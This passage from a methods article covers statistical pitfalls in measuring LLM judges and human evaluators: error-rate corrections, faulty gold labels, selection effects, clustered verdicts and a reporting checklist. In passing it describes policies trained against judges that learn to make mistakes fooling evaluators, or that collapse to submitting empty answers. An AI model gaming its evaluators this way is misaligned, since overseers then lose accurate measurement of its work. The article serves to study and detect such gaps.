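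Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for judges and show that it remains unbiased when the share of correct outputs changes. They assume, however, that the judge's error rate on correct outputs and its error rate on wrong outputs both stay the same. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates these two rates on a small labelled sample and builds a significance test from them, so it needs the same assumption.

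Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that makes a different assumption. It takes the approval rate over all outputs and adds the average difference between gold label and verdict in a small labelled sample. Before training, 50% of the outputs are correct and evaluators approve 60%, so the adjustment is −10 points. If the experimenter applies it to the 72% approval after training, the estimate is 62%. The opening section described two ways of reaching 72% approval, and neither method can tell them apart with old labels:

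| What happened during training | True correctness | Rogan–Gladen with old rates | Prediction-powered inference with old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy improved and the evaluators' error rates stayed the same | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| The policy didn't improve and the false positive rate rose to 64% | 50% | 80% | 62% |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this with a real judge. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's (J of 0.09, compared with 0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with a single set of error rates for both models increased that false deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.4 to 49.3, so the wrong conclusion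 looked certain.

Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels got the direction right, putting Gemma 14.9 points ahead, but its interval (5.9 to 23.7) still did not contain the true value. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, Fiedler found no significant difference in J between them, yet using shared error rates still produced a significant difference in estimated accuracy. Failing to detect a change in error rates therefore doesn't justify reusing the old ones.

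### What fresh labels can buy

Measuring the error rates again on the trained policy's outputs removes the bias, but the corrected estimate may be too imprecise to use. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every sampling error. Suppose evaluators judge 1,000 outputs and the experimenter has gold labels for 200 others, half of them correct. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected estimate in the worked example has a margin of error of about 17 points before training and 42 points after it. Averaging the gold labels of 200 randomly chosen outputs, without using the evaluators, gives a margin of about 7 points.

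When half the outputs are correct, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs must be right about 85% of the time for the correction to beat using the labels alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

Improved versions of prediction-powered inference avoid the very wide margins by giving an uninformative judge little weight, but they also gain little from such a judge. In the worked example, combining 200 gold labels with unlimited evaluator verdicts would give the precision of about 240 gold labels before training and 207 after it. The squared correlation between verdicts and gold labels is 0.17 before training and 0.03 after. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge only when this figure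 is at least 0.4 and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo's software also does not apply the method with fewer than 15 human labels, partly because earlier work found that it performs poorly with very few.

Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores produced false positives, and for many measures of agreement between people and judges, these were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random noise can make even a small bias towards one group of outputs look significant.

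An option that needs fewer gold labels is to use them only to check whether an old calibration still works. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used one policy's responses to learn how to convert a judge's scores into those of a stronger model, GPT-5. They then tested whether the average conversion error was zero on other policies. The conversion passed for three policies, including one that used a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, overestimating its average quality by 0.31 on their scale. Running this test at each checkpoint would give early warning that a judge is becoming unreliable, but a small sample can miss a modest shift. The test also inherits any mistakes in GPT-5's scores.

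### Wrong gold labels

The gold standard's own errors distort the evaluation error rate. Let e be the evaluator's real error rate and g the gold standard's. When there are only two possible verdicts, the evaluator and the gold standard disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent:

apparent error rate = e(1 − g) + g(1 − e) = e + g − 2eg

With a gold standard that is wrong 10% of the time, the evaluators' real error rates of 30% and 42% in the worked example would appear as 34% and 43.6%. Both rates look too high, but the rise between them shrinks from 12 points to 9.6. Independent label errors always multiply a change by 1 − 2g, where g is the gold standard's error rate, so they can't create a gap where there is none.

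The same formula gives an idea of how much disagreement to blame on a judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's votes on 68% of comparisons between chatbots. If a fifth of the votes were wrong, independently of GPT-5.2's mistakes, its real error rate would be about 20%, not 32%. (Some of the votes were ties, so the calculation is only approximate.)

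If errors aren't independent, the experimenter also needs the share of outputs on which both are wrong, b:

apparent error rate = e + g − 2b

Suppose the errors are independent before training, so b is 3%, but the policy then learns to make mistakes that fool both the evaluator and the gold standard. If the evaluator now shares every gold-standard error, b rises to 10%. The evaluator's apparent error rate then falls from 34% to 32%, while its real error rate rises from 30% to 42%. The Meta and Yale experiment is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

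Even independent label errors can create a false trend in the false positive rate. Suppose an evaluator always accepts 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, and the gold standard mislabels 10% of each. When half of 100 outputs are correct, the gold standard labels 50 as wrong, including 5 that are correct. The evaluator accepts 22 of those 50, an apparent false positive rate of 44%. When the policy improves to 90% correct, the gold standard labels 18 outputs as wrong, including 9 that are correct. The apparent rate rises to 60%, although the evaluator's true false positive rate is still 40%.

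Error rates of this size are realistic. Gupta and Joshi cite faulty reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and wrong labels on about 20% of PRM800K, a collection of graded steps from mathematical solutions. Experimenters often recheck only the outputs on which the evaluator and the gold standard disagree, which misses the errors that both make. They should also recheck a random sample of the outputs on which the two agree.

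### Selection of questions

If training fixes a policy's obvious mistakes first, the policy will also seem to have become more misleading, even if its remaining wrong outputs are no more convincing than before. Suppose a policy produces 50 wrong outputs, 30 with obvious errors and 20 with subtle ones. Evaluators accept 20% of the first group and 70% of the second, which is 6 and 14 outputs, so the false positive rate is 40%. If training then corrects 25 of the outputs with obvious errors, evaluators accept 1 of the remaining 5 and 14 of the 20 with subtle errors, and the rate rises to 60%.

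Comparing the policies only on questions that both got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, solves this. The starting policy's rate on those 25 questions was already 60%, so the apparent increase disappears. The result doesn't apply to questions that only one policy got wrong.

### Few evaluators and many verdicts

Verdicts by the same person tend to be similar because some people are more lenient or more careful than others. The formula for a panel's effective votes therefore applies to each person's verdicts too. Suppose ten people give 25 verdicts each, with a correlation of only 0.05 between any two verdicts by the same person. Their 250 verdicts give as much information as about 114 independent ones, and the margin of error on an error rate near 46% grows from 6 percentage points to 9. Collecting more verdicts from the same ten people could never raise the effective number above 200, but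 splitting the original 250 among twenty people would raise it to about 160.

If the same people judge both policies' outputs, constant differences in leniency between judges cancel out. Differences in how easily the trained policy misleads each judge remain, so the statistical test should use judges rather than verdicts as the unit of analysis, as Wen and colleagues did in their paired test.

When several outputs share a prompt, prompts need the same treatment. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of points from different reviews as similar or not. The pairs all came from reviews of 82 scientific papers. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers repeatedly drew 82 papers at random, with replacement, and kept all of each paper's pairs together. They also redrew GPT-5.4's error rates each time, so the intervals reflect uncertainty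 about both the judge and the papers.

### Several comparisons and a single training run

An experimenter who tests ten unrelated differences at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if none of the differences is real. With three tests, the chance is 14%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. If it were applied to the three settings of Wen and colleagues, both results for questions would remain significant, but the result for programs would not. Under the less strict Holm correction, the result for programs would narrowly remain significant too.

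Collecting more verdicts can't make up for having only one training run. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 10 runs against the same kind of judge differed only in their random seeds, and 5 of them collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers. Someone who did only one run would have had an even chance of concluding that the judge was safe. Five runs without a collapse would be better evidence, but would still be compatible with a collapse rate of up to 45%. Several of the main results on training with faulty rewards each come from a single run.

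### Ratings that people can't account for

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold the preferences that reward models learn from. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better of two AI responses in 20 comparisons. After four of the comparisons, Wu presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen and asked why it was better. Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 cases, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then praised the other response for its "specific and accurate information".

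The 91% probably overstates how often people failed to notice. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person mentioned it in their explanation, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in many cases only in a questionnaire afterwards. The next page also didn't show the two responses side by side. The 95% confidence interval, 86% to 94%, was calculated as if the 200 cases were independent. If they were, about 34 people would have missed all four swaps, but 39 did, so the interval is somewhat too narrow.

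The experiment shows that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made. It doesn't show that their original choices were wrong, because they made those before the swap. Similarly, the verdicts of Wen and colleagues' evaluators are evidence that they accepted wrong answers, but the written explanations used to find out what had misled them are weaker evidence of why.

Replacing people with LLM judges doesn't remove the instability. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their own reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only their choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts without any such pressure when it answered with ordinary randomness.

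Random reversals don't create a gap if they are equally common before and after training. They lower the apparent discrimination both times, which makes any real change look smaller. A false gap can appear if reversals are more common for one policy's outputs. This is plausible because people agreed less about summaries written after preference training. An experimenter can check for this by having evaluators judge some outputs from each policy twice.

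Unstable labels can also affect the proxy without much reducing its measured accuracy. When Wu swapped 10% of the preference labels in a training set, a small reward model's accuracy on fresh comparisons fell by only 0.9 points. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information. Choosing the best of up to 64 responses with the resulting model didn't improve gold scores, but the model's own scores for the chosen responses kept rising with the number of responses. This is an extreme case of regression toward the mean. The highest of 64 random scores is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the gap grows even when the proxy's scores are unrelated to quality.

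### Biases that turn out to be something else

A judge may accept many of its own wrong answers because it favours itself, or because it couldn't solve the problems and is bad at recognizing anyone's wrong answers to them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. They counted only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own answer as self-preference.

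On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the 11 judges gave their own wrong answers an average probability of 39%. Subtracting the probability for other models' wrong answers left only 2 points, and the difference was statistically significant for just two judges. Roytburg and colleagues report an average reduction of 98.76%, but that figure is inflated because some judges favoured other models' answers, which cancelled out some of the real self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points, although this result is based on only 20 wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the 11 judges still showed statistically significant self-preference.

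Wen and colleagues had a similar control for the effect of training, because both policies argued for the same wrong answers.

Length needs similar care, because a judge that prefers longer outputs may be right. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that length correlated with human quality scores at 0.79 in a collection of machine-written summaries. Correcting the judge's verdicts for length reduced its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction helped only on a benchmark where the extra length added no content. Removing the effect of length from a gold judge's scores may therefore remove some real improvement along with the bias.

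### What to report

Fiedler and Gupta and Joshi both propose lists of what researchers should disclose about an imperfect evaluator. Together with the checks above, they suggest that a report of a gap should state:

- what the gold standard is, how often it is wrong, and whether its errors are likely to coincide with the evaluator's
- approval and correctness before and after training, with both the false positive and the false negative rate, and the number of outputs behind each
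- which policy's outputs, from which checkpoint, the error rates come from, and any correction applied to the scores
- how the experimenter chose the questions and checkpoints, and how many comparisons they made
- how many people or judges gave verdicts, how many each gave, and whether the confidence intervals allow for this
- how often evaluators reverse their verdicts when they see the same output again
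- how many training runs there were, including those that showed no gap
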